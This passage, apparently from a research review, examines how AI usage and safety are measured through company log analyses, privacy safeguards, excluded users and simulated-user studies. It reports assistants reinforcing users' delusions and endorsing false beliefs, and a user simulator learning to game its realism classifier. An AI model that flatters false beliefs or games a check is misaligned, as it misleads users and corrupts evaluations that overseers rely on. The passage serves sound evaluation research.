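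Switching models within a session also affects the results. Gemini models did worse later in a session, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's decline was much smaller when the previous winning reply had also come from a Gemini model. Such data would not show an assistant slowly reinforcing a user's delusion over several weeks.

Arenas also discourage work with private material. Singh and colleagues report a limit of 12,000 characters per prompt, too short for many contracts or medical records. Under LMArena's *Privacy Policy*, the outside companies supplying the models may access and use personal information that visitors share, so visitors have good reason not to paste in confidential files such as payroll records. LMArena has since opened Code Arena, where models carry out multi-step programming tasks, so arenas now include some agentic use. But deleting the wrong file in a demonstration project does far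 less damage than deleting one in a company's own systems, and visitors have less reason to notice or report the mistake.

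## Reports that AI companies publish from their private logs

Several AI companies publish statistics from their production logs, so the data aren't limited to people who volunteered for a sample or found a demonstration site. But the company chooses which conversations to count and releases only totals, and both practices tend to remove rare and troubling conversations.

### How Clio summarises traffic

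Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study what people do with Claude without having staff read their chats. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clio*, it works in five steps:

1. A model notes several attributes of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details. Software counts simpler things, such as the number of exchanges.
2. Another program turns each description of a task into a list of numbers, so that similar tasks get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups. It assigns each one to the nearest of several centre points, moves each point to the middle of its group, and repeats.
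3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details. A further check removes groups whose summaries still contain some.
5. Clio arranges the thousands of groups into a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance down to narrow ones such as writing a dark comedy. Analysts can browse it and colour the groups by, for example, the share of refusals.

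Private details include anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff.

The earlier invented conversation about a father's blood pressure might end up in a group called "Explain how to manage high blood pressure at home". His kidney trouble, the extra tablet and the assistant's answer about salt would disappear. Any sign that the advice was dangerous would also disappear, unless analysts had told the model to rate the advice.

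To test the grouping, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in several languages, on topics fixed in advance. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $48.81, so a company can afford to analyse far more traffic than a team could read.

An accuracy of 94% is good enough for common topics but not for rare ones. Random guessing would score 5%, which implies about 20 categories. If the errors spread evenly, each category would wrongly receive about 0.3% of all conversations. That hardly matters for a category whose true share is 10%, but one whose true share is 0.1% would appear about four times its true size. Artificial conversations written to fit a topic are probably also easier to sort than real ones, which drift between topics.

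Tamkin and colleagues applied Clio to a million conversations from Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans, and to WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in each of the three. WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested what the models could or would do.

Anthropic also uses Clio to find misuse. The company uncovered and banned a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. Coordinated misuse like this can be invisible in any single conversation.

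### What a minimum group size hides

Discarding small groups protects privacy, but it also hides rare harms. Suppose a company analyses 100,000 conversations and publishes only groups of 25 or more. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would appear about ten times, too few to publish. The company would need 250,000 conversations to expect 25 cases, and more to be confident of reaching that number.

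A larger sample doesn't help if the cases come from very few people. Someone who talks to an assistant every day about a growing delusion may produce hundreds of conversations, but a rule requiring a minimum number of separate accounts would still remove them. Removing them is reasonable because a description of them might identify the person.

Harms can also go unnoticed in large groups of conversations. If a report groups conversations by task, ten in which the assistant endorsed a delusion could end up among thousands about physics, religion or relationships. Each group's summary would describe what most of its conversations have in common.

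A company can avoid these problems when it knows what to look for. It can ask a model the same question about every conversation, such as whether the assistant encouraged self-harm, and publish only the total, which doesn't identify anyone. But the model's mistakes can make the total inaccurate. If a million conversations include 100 real cases, and the model wrongly flags one in a thousand of the harmless ones, the total will include about 1,000 false alarms.

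The minimum group size therefore interferes most with the search for problems nobody thought to ask about, which is one of Clio's main purposes. Companies could show how much is left out by publishing the share of conversations in discarded groups and a combined failure rate for those groups.

### How much the summaries leak

Companies could set a lower minimum if they knew that summaries never revealed private information. Anthropic audited a Clio run on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final group summaries. But the relevant sample size is the number of summaries, which is much smaller than 5,000. If there were 100, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3% on the rate of summaries containing private information.

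*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a riskier design, in which software sorts conversations into groups and summarises each group by quoting typical examples. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations on 24 topics and planted "canaries", such as unique fake email addresses and phone numbers, at a rate of 60%. The software produced 54 groups, 52 of which contained canaries. At least one canary leaked from 50 of those 52.

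There were so many canaries that a method that quotes users was almost certain to leak them. This is not an estimate of Clio's leak rate, because Clio writes new descriptions instead of quoting users.

Mehta then published only groups with at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an email address, phone number, US postcode or canary, and the leaks stopped. But Mehta had written the deletion rules to match the canaries and did not test the two safeguards separately, so the minimum group size may have contributed little.

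The safeguards also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32. The 22 lost groups contained only about 7% of the canaries, which would represent about 7% of the conversations if Mehta's program scattered canaries evenly. A reader would still learn about nearly all of the traffic but would miss two-fifths of the topics. This is a small loss for a study of what most people do, but the missing topics may be the important ones for a safety researcher.

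### Urania's formal guarantee

A Google Research team tried to replace such rules of thumb with a mathematical guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect what a company publishes. For any possible result, and whether we add the conversation or remove it:

*P(result from one set of logs) ≤ eᵋ × P(same result from the other set) + δ*

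The two sets of logs differ by a single conversation. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. If both are zero, the conversation has no effect on the results. If ε is 1, the conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise at three points. It first finds the centres of the groups with a noisy version of k-means. It then adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that appear too small. Next, it samples conversations from the remaining groups, a model chooses up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. A model then writes each group's summary from the most frequent keywords, without seeing any conversation. The total ε is the sum of the values for the three noisy steps.

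The team tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the topics it found were among those found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio. The ε column below gives the total ε for the three steps, excluding a further ε of 1 for choosing the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability (ignoring δ) | Topics captured |
|---|---|---|---|
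| Very low privacy | 16 | 8.9 million | 72.3% |
| Low | 13 | 442,000 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 7 | 1,100 | 27.1% |
| High | 4 | 55 | 7.8% |
| No privacy | unlimited | unlimited | 90.7% |

The setting that captures most topics offers almost no guarantee, and the strictest setting loses more than 90% of the topics. Moving from the weakest setting to the next weakest reduced the number of summaries by 11% but topic coverage by 36%. Liu, Cohen and colleagues suspect that the noisy grouping may systematically drop certain kinds of conversation, though they can't tell which. Rare kinds seem the most likely to be dropped.

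Urania's surviving summaries are also vaguer. When one user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio labeled the conversation "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania labeled it "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A model judge chose Urania's summaries as better 62–70% of the time, but it gave both systems average scores below 1.4 out of 5, so this result means little.

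The guarantee also covers one conversation at a time. Someone with ten conversations in the logs gets a much weaker guarantee, because the values of ε add up across conversations as well.

Actual leaks may be much rarer than the formal limits allow. The team ran both systems 200 times on sets of 100 artificial conversations. Half of the sets included one sensitive health conversation, which the team tried to detect from the summaries. Detection scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With 100 runs of each kind, chance typically moves the score by about 0.04, so the test barely distinguishes the two systems. The detector was also simple, and a determined attacker might do better.

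### Whose conversations the companies count

Privacy rules affect what a company publishes about its sample. The company has usually removed many conversations before that.

The best-known usage study is *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard. (The donation study from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan has the same main title.) The Chatterji study covers 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, and found that the share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. OpenAI continues the work in Signals, a regularly updated dataset. Its October 2026 edition, *Signals individual data* (2026), runs to September 2026.

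Anthropic's counterpart is the Economic Index, which has a June edition (Anthropic, 2026). For Microsoft, the table uses the Copilot sample that Hicke and Tomlinson compared with WildChat.

| | ChatGPT: 2025 study and Signals | Claude: Economic Index, June 2026 | Copilot: Hicke and Tomlinson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products and plans | Free, Plus and Pro; Signals adds Go | Chat, Cowork and Claude Code | English-language interface, 2024 |
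| Business accounts | Excludes them | Main text gives no rule; the Clio study excluded them | Unclear |
| API calls | Excludes them | Includes those sent directly to Anthropic | Excludes them |
| Under-18s | Excludes those who declare their age | Anthropic bars them but doesn't check ages at sign-up | Unclear |
| Training opt-outs, deleted chats | Signals excludes both | Main text gives no rule | Unclear |
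| Temporary chats | Presumably excludes them | Main text gives no rule | Unclear |
| Demographics | Age from users, gender from first names, location from IP addresses | Survey linked to usage | Groups users by days active |

The rules for Signals come from OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, as it stood in early 2026. That page doesn't mention Temporary Chats, but OpenAI promises in its *Data Controls FAQ* to delete them after 30 days and to review them only for abuse, which should rule out using them in economic research. The 2025 study also covered only people who had logged in, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*.

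People who opt out of training are unlikely to be typical users. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six developers it examined train on users' chats by default, so anyone who has opted out has had to change a setting. Opting out can also reduce how long a company keeps a user's data. Anthropic keeps it for 30 days if the user has opted out and for five years otherwise.

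Signals leaves out accounts that OpenAI has banned or deactivated. This may be the most damaging exclusion for safety research, even though it looks like routine cleaning. Many of the people OpenAI caught misusing ChatGPT are missing, so a misuse rate calculated from the remaining accounts would mostly measure misuse that OpenAI failed to catch. OpenAI's 2026 study of adoption also leaves banned users out of its analysis of how people's use changes over time, along with minors and people who sent no messages in the 28 days after signing up.

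### How sampling and labelling change the totals

The 2025 study and Signals also sample messages differently. The study picked conversations at random and then one message from each, whereas Signals gives every message an equal chance. If one conversation has two user messages and another has 98, the long one supplies half of the sample under the first method and 98% under the second. OpenAI acknowledges that this difference changes some of the reported shares. A problem that arises mainly in very long conversations would look much more common in Signals, even if users' behaviour had stayed the same.

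A model then labels each sampled message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. The label can't reflect anything further back, such as a suicide attempt the user mentioned fifty messages earlier.

OpenAI's researchers didn't read private messages, so they checked the labels against human judgements on WildChat. The accuracy of statistics about private traffic therefore depends partly on a proxy source whose users differ from those of at least one mainstream product. The Thoughtful Technologist, a newsletter, criticises the 2025 study for using only 149 WildChat conversations and notes that the human labellers often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 for conversation topic and 0.13 for interaction quality. This gives some support to claims about broad topics but very little to claims about how well conversations went.

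Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index has a related problem. Anthropic (2026) asked Claude questions about anonymised transcripts from November 2025, including how successful Claude had been. The closest thing in the index to a failure rate is therefore Claude's assessment of its own performance.

Leaving out agentic products such as Claude Code changes which tasks and models a sample represents. In the June report, the typical chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session that produced a blog had a single human prompt. Opus, Anthropic's most capable line of models in the report, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. OpenAI warns that Signals probably understates business and technical use because it omits enterprise accounts and Codex, its coding agent.

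Results also depend on when the sample was taken. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used a sample from seven days, but Anthropic now samples continuously. The share of conversations that were personal rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. An estimate of how many people get bad tax advice, based on that week alone, would be far too high for the rest of the year.

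### How the companies work out who their users are

OpenAI doesn't ask for users' gender, so it guesses from first names and leaves out users whose names are not typically masculine or feminine. Breakdowns by age include only users who stated their age. IP addresses give the wrong country for some VPN users, who may include many of the people using ChatGPT in places where it is unavailable.

To study users' jobs and education, Chatterji and colleagues used a data clean room, a secure system that lets researchers run approved queries on linked data without seeing individual records. The system returned results only for groups of at least 100 users, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. This is another minimum group size, and it could hide a problem that affects, say, social workers in a small country.

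Anthropic surveyed a random sample of Claude users and kept about 9,700 respondents who had at least five recent sessions. Only 12% were women. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers. Anthropic says the survey doesn't represent the general population. It may not represent Claude's users either, because people chose whether to answer and Anthropic excluded those who had used Claude less often.

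### Children, teenagers and companion apps

Surveys can serve as an outside check because they can reach people the companies leave out. Nearly half of US children aged 9 to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to a Common Sense Media survey reported in OPB's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots, new research shows* (October 2026). OpenAI excludes users who say they are under 18 from its data, and Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to have an account. A 12-year-old who claims to be 19 stays in the data but counts as an adult.

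Microsoft allows minors to use Copilot and doesn't train its models on the data of signed-in users under 18. That rule applies to training, so Microsoft's usage studies could still include those users' conversations.

We can't tell from the survey how much of the traffic comes from children, because someone who has used a chatbot may have tried it only once. If minors had 10% of conversations and the assistant failed them five times as often as it failed adults, the failure rate across all conversations would be 1.4 times the adult rate. But some failures, such as sexual role-play with a child, can happen only to minors, so a sample limited to adults, like the donated histories, can't contain them.

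A second survey suggests that young people use companion apps. Gallup asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about AI, and 33% said they had used it as a companion (404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, November 2026). By contrast, Chatterji and colleagues found that self-expression made up a relatively small share of ChatGPT messages.

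The two findings are compatible. If a third of users treated an assistant as a companion in one conversation out of fifty, such conversations would make up less than 1% of the traffic. Young people may also seek companionship from apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which none of these company reports cover. The youngest people in Gallup's survey are minors and would be missing from OpenAI's figures. Low shares of emotional conversation in the reports on ChatGPT and Claude are therefore poor evidence that few young people rely on AI for company.

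### Can outsiders check the figures?

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) complain that independent evaluators have to take the companies' usage reports "at face value". Outsiders can't check whether a label was right, redefine a category or look for a harm the company didn't count.

Outside experiments can't easily replace access to a company's logs. Kirgis and colleagues used a simulated user to hold 56 conversations on delusional and conspiratorial themes with two ChatGPT models. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on ChatGPT's website. When they retested one model through the API two months later, its behaviour had reversed. An outsider whose results differ from a company's may have tested a different version of the product.

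The methods are also hard to test. Anthropic has not published the code for Clio, so Liu, Cohen and colleagues had to write their own simplified version. Privacy is one reason for secrecy, but Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition also discourages companies from releasing usage data, even when publication would serve the public.

The companies respond partly by releasing data. Anyone can download the statistics behind Signals and reuse them with attribution, according to the notes to the latest edition (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI (2026) argues in its report launching Signals that a regular, standardised source can support independent analysis and replace debate based on anecdotes. Anthropic also releases data with the Economic Index, and the June edition separates chat and Cowork from API traffic.

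Researchers can use these releases to compare countries or months, look for inconsistencies between editions, or test a claim about trends. But the rows are counts of labels that a model assigned. If the model mistook a suicidal message for a request for writing help, researchers could not detect the error from the released data.

Involving outsiders is a stronger reply. The Stanford team that wrote its own questions about Claude.ai traffic was an early example, although Anthropic's staff ran the analysis. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

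In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

If these arrangements extend to conversation logs, an assessor could rerun a usage report with the banned accounts put back, or with a smaller minimum group size, and publish only how much the totals changed. That would measure the effect of the company's choices without exposing anyone's conversations.

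## Synthetic personas and simulated users

Researchers who can't see a company's logs can also produce conversations by having one language model play the user while another answers, as Kirgis and colleagues did for their 56 conversations on delusional themes. This avoids self-selection because nobody has to share or donate conversations. But the researchers choose who the simulated users are and what they want, and a model generates their behavior.

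### How a simulated conversation works

Most studies of this kind follow four steps:

1. The researchers write a persona or draw one from a collection, for example a 58-year-old bus driver who has just learned that he has type 2 diabetes.
2. They give him a goal, such as planning a week of meals, and sometimes a list of facts to reveal or a manner of speaking.
3. One model plays the bus driver and writes to the assistant under test. The two exchange messages until the first model signals that it has finished or the conversation reaches a set limit.
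4. A program or another model scores the assistant, for instance by checking whether it made the right booking or gave harmful advice.

The first two steps of a simulation set the mix of users and requests, which in a log depends on who used the assistant. The third step determines whether the conversations within each group are typical.

### Personas invented by models

Chan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced Persona Hub, an early large collection from Tencent, in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*. They showed a model passages from the web and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. This would miss people with little presence online, so they also asked the model who was close to each persona, and repeated this step six times. For example, a nurse at a children's hospital led to a child, and a shelter worker led to a beggar. After removing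 near-duplicates, they had just over a billion personas.

Chan and colleagues wanted varied training data, such as maths problems, and their collection of personas suits that purpose. But it doesn't show how common each kind of person is. If a thousand web pages each suggested a tired mother with a feverish baby, removing near-duplicates would leave only one or a few such personas. The children in the collection are also likely to be those whom adults write about, such as hospital patients.

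Later collections are larger or more detailed. *MatrAIx* (2026) has 8.3 billion records, about one for every person alive. *PersonaFactory* (2026) has 743,010 personas, each with a background and a writing style. A model derives the style from the persona's age, education, native language and ease with technology, so the writing of a 75-year-old who left school early reflects the model's assumptions about how such people write. All of the personas are aged 18 to 80 because the researchers consider it unethical to simulate minors, so children are missing here, as they are from the donated histories.

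### Personas matched to a census

Official statistics can supply the demographic mix of personas instead. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes drawing age, gender, education, occupation and income from census data, then having a model fill in the rest. NVIDIA builds its Nemotron-Personas datasets in a similar way, and *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) reports ten regional datasets for places with about 2.4 billion people in total.

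Song and Hong (*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, 2026) checked the Korean dataset of a million records. They divided adults into 204 groups by sex, age and province and compared each group's share with the population register for April 2026. The largest error in the share of any combination of these groups, calculated as half the sum of the absolute differences, was 1.81 percentage points, similar to the margin of error of a survey of about 2,900 people. Compared with the 2024 census of Korean nationals, it was only 0.56 points.

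That is a close match, but Song and Hong consider such a match necessary, not sufficient, because the personas within a group may still respond differently from the real people in it. Safety researchers also need a different population, since an assistant's users are not a cross-section of a country's residents. Women were a small minority in Anthropic's survey of Claude users, so a panel that is half women could represent Claude's traffic poorly even if the model played every persona well.

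### What models add to a persona

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, measured what happens as a model writes more of the persona. They first drew 1,000 basic profiles for each US state from census data, without using a model. Six open models then added details, first from fixed categories such as income bands, then in free-form answers on topics such as politics and leisure, and finally as whole life stories. The researchers used the resulting personas, about a million in total, to simulate elections and opinion surveys.

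In a simulation of the 2024 presidential election with Llama 3.1 70B, the basic profiles came closest to the real result. The personas with the most model-written content produced a Democratic win in every state. The direction of the bias depends on the model, since Yi-34B leaned right.

The change in tone matters more for safety. Descriptions became more positive as the models wrote more of them, with many mentions of love, pride, family and community and few of hardship. Researchers who sample from such a collection will get few personas who are lonely, in debt or in crisis unless they look for them specifically.

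Asking a model for personas with particular personality traits can also skew their demographics. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 826 simulated personality questionnaires and asked for a person to match each one. GPT-4o's personas were 99% white and 0.1% conservative, and GPT-3.5's were 91% women. Raising every score for psychoticism, a scale associated with coldness and aggression, to its maximum increased the non-binary share of GPT-4o's personas from 29% to 89%. If an assistant treats one of these personas badly, a tester can't tell whether it reacted to the persona's hostility or to its gender identity. GPT-3.5's personas showed almost no such shift, and newer models may behave differently from both, so testers need to check the model they use.

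Basing personas on real people's writing may reduce bias. *Synthia* (2025) builds its personas from social media posts and reports less systematic bias than with fully invented ones, but people who post publicly are a self-selected group.

### Simulators trained on real messages

Even an accurate persona doesn't make a model write like a person, because developers train assistants to be clear, complete and helpful. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw pairs of dialogues based on the same user profile and picked the one they thought had a real user. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user in the other dialogue. When TRACER-7B, a small model trained to imitate users, played that role, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

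*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* explains how to train a simulator called UserLM-2.0. The researchers first trained a small model to write the human side of WildChat conversations. They then rewarded it for conveying its task and for fooling a classifier trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They had to keep retraining the classifier because, when they left it unchanged, the simulator soon learned to fool it with longer messages and fewer turns.

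GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only prompted to act as a user, conveyed its tasks well but passed as natural in 10.2% of conversations, compared with 71.8% for UserLM-2.0. The test was fairly lenient, since a conversation passed if it fooled any one of three detectors. When the simulator also had to convey at least 80% of the task and end the conversation properly, 46.2% of UserLM-2.0's conversations passed, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. UserLM-2.0 learned only from the non-toxic part of WildChat, so it had few examples of abusive or sexual requests.

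Asking a model to judge realism is a poor substitute for comparing simulated users with people. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an automated judge gave simulated users a higher average quality score (0.85) than a reference set of dialogues (0.77), partly because it rated long, cooperative conversations more highly. Four studies from 2026 compare simulated users with people directly.

### The same customers, played by people and by models

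*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline bookings and shop orders while following company rules, and a model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people in the United States play the same customers in all 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

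When simulating users, GPT-4o wrote three words or fewer in 1.0% of its messages, compared with 29.0% of people's messages. Politeness markers such as "please" and "thanks" appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person typed only a name and postcode and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and needed three.

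The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable, which understated the failure rate by a factor of 1.6 (22.2% instead of 36.4%). The agent did worse with four models trained to imitate people or users than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues think this is because those models played complicated roles badly. One of them, an earlier UserLM, sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

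A task counted as successful here if the shop's or airline's database ended up in the expected state. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. The comparison between people and simulators is still fair because the same check was applied to both, but neither success rate measures how many customers would have been satisfied. Having a model rate the same conversations didn't solve this problem, because GPT-5.1 overestimated how human the agent had seemed to people by 55% of the rating scale.

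Telling a simulator to be more difficult does not necessarily make it behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of emotion became rarer, expressions of uncertainty rose to twice the human rate, and the simulated success rates moved further from the real ones.

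The participants were also playing a role, with no real flight or refund at stake. Real customers may be less patient than they were, and if so, the true gap would be larger.

### Whom the simulator resembles

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) used 18 of τ-bench's shopping tasks and recruited people in four countries, about 40 in most groups. Each participant completed four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. Politeness markers appeared in more of the simulated users' turns than the human participants' turns (39.2% versus 19.9%), as did questions (18.8% versus 9.8%).

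The researchers grouped tasks into six difficulty levels by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user, and chose three tasks from each level. They then measured the calibration error, their term for the average gap between the simulated and human success rates across the levels. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group they recruited in every country.

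| Participants | Calibration error (percentage points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, white, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, Black, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The success rates for the different countries are too close to distinguish statistically. The gap is clearer within the United States, where the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with white participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% with Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English, across all ages. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. The study selected participants on race and dialect together, so it can't separate their effects.

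Because the tasks were spread evenly from 0% to 100% simulated success, the simulated average was 50% by design. That is almost the same as the average for the white American participants, but more than 10 points too high for the Black participants. So the same simulator can be roughly right about one group's average and wrong about another's.

Simulation can also be accurate on average but wrong about individual tasks. With American users, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user, and 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. Chance probably explains part of why this gap is so small. If the agent's true simulated success rate on a task is 20%, it will still fail all five attempts about a third of the time, which puts the task in the hardest level.

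Failures also had different causes. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. Human users were more often at fault than simulated ones, typically because they misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. A developer who relied on the simulation might fix the agent's mistakes without learning that it handles confused customers badly.

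The choice of simulator also affects the results. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

### Wording, requests and feedback

*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks than customer service. It uses 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M on 16 subjects, from cybersecurity to poetry. In each, the user had spent at least four turns on one task. The researchers summarised the task and had seven simulators attempt it with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. One simulator was the earlier UserLM. The other six paired each of three general-purpose models with either a generic persona ("a human user") or one written to fit the task.

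The distances in the table run from 0, where simulated and real users have the same mix of behaviours, to 100, where the mixes don't overlap. Feedback covers reactions such as praise, complaints and requests to try again. Personal details include health, relationships and past events.

| Who played the user | Words per conversation | Distance in feedback | Distance in personal details |
|---|---|---|---|
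| Real people | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic persona | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fitted persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.2, generic persona | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, fitted persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 3, generic persona | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, fitted persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |

Fitting the persona to the task made all three general-purpose models less realistic in what they revealed about themselves. Models tend to repeat the biography they are given, but real people seldom explain who they are when they want a recipe. The simulators also gave far more praise than real users did.

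Simulated users also broke tasks down differently from real users. Real users mostly asked for information or a finished piece of writing, while simulated users often asked for analysis or guidance on method. With job applications, people typically told the assistant to write the CV, while GPT-4o-mini, playing the user, asked how to improve one. The simulated conversations would therefore be better for testing the assistant's advice than for testing whether it invents qualifications when it writes the CV itself.

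UserLM did best on most measures, but it had the advantage of being trained on WildChat, which supplied some of the test conversations. The real conversations come from proxy sources, and those from WildChat include only its non-toxic part.

### Reactions to disagreement

All of these differences concern how often simulated users do something. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested whether simulated users respond to what the assistant does. Huang found 1,777 WildChat conversations in which the assistant clearly challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Several models then wrote the user's next message. Another model judged whether each real or simulated message pushed back, meaning it doubted or rejected what the assistant said or insisted on the user's view.

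| Who wrote the next message | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real users pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them, but Luna pushed back equally often whether or not it disagreed. Sonnet and Opus, which Huang tried on only about 200 conversations, changed their behaviour in response to disagreement about as much as people did, but pushed back far too often overall. A simulator can therefore match how often real users push back on average without matching how they react to disagreement, or the reverse.

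Luna mostly reacted to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a claim that a model judged false, Luna objected 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, the user argued that, seen from outside, nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed that an outside observer never sees it happen. The real user then restated the argument, whereas Luna, playing the same user, explained why the argument was wrong.

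A simulated user like Luna could hide a serious fault in an assistant. If the assistant agrees with a real user's false belief, the user will usually carry on, and the assistant may go on to reinforce it. Luna will often correct the error and stop the reinforcement, so the test would make the assistant look safer than it is.

Luna pushed back less than real users, but the size of the gap is uncertain. After a challenge, Luna often replied that the assistant had misunderstood, which Huang didn't count as pushback. Counting all these replies would close the gap. Huang examined 40 of them and concluded that about half were insistence, and counting only that share would narrow the gap without closing it. The judge was also one of the GPT models in the table. Showing Luna examples of real replies didn't help. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown brought its reactions closer to people's,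 but the same prompt told it to react to the assistant's agreement or disagreement, so it may have just been following that instruction.

### Which way the errors run

For ordinary tasks, the bias usually makes assistants look more capable than they are. Simulated users explain what they need, stay polite and give praise, so they seldom reveal when an assistant can't handle a vague or irritable customer. Huang's simulators were mostly less agreeable than people, but Luna and Sol objected most when the assistant was wrong, which gives it a chance to recover that real users might not give it.

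None of the four studies tested personas scripted to be in crisis or to intend harm, so the direction of the error is less certain for dangerous conversations. One likely problem is that simulated users, who tend to reveal too much, will state harmful intentions that real users have reason to hide. A model playing a fraudster who targets old people might write, "I need a message to convince an elderly woman that I'm her grandson so she'll send me money", and the assistant would refuse. A real fraudster might instead write, "text to my gran, lost my phone, this is my new number, keep it short".

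The scripted version makes the risk look more obvious than it is, so an assistant that passes this test may still help a real fraudster. Similarly, a persona described as suicidal may say so in the first message, while a real person may only hint at it after an hour of talking about work.

Simulated users can also err in the opposite direction. A model scripted to keep pressing for 30 turns may produce failures that hardly any real user would reach.

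### Situations nobody should wait to observe

Despite these faults, simulation can test situations that are too rare or dangerous to study in real traffic. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 involves a certain emergency, and the assistant handles 5% of those badly. A researcher would need about 20 million real conversations to expect ten failures, and people might be hurt in all ten. If the simulated users were realistic, 200 simulated conversations about the emergency would be enough, without putting anyone at risk.

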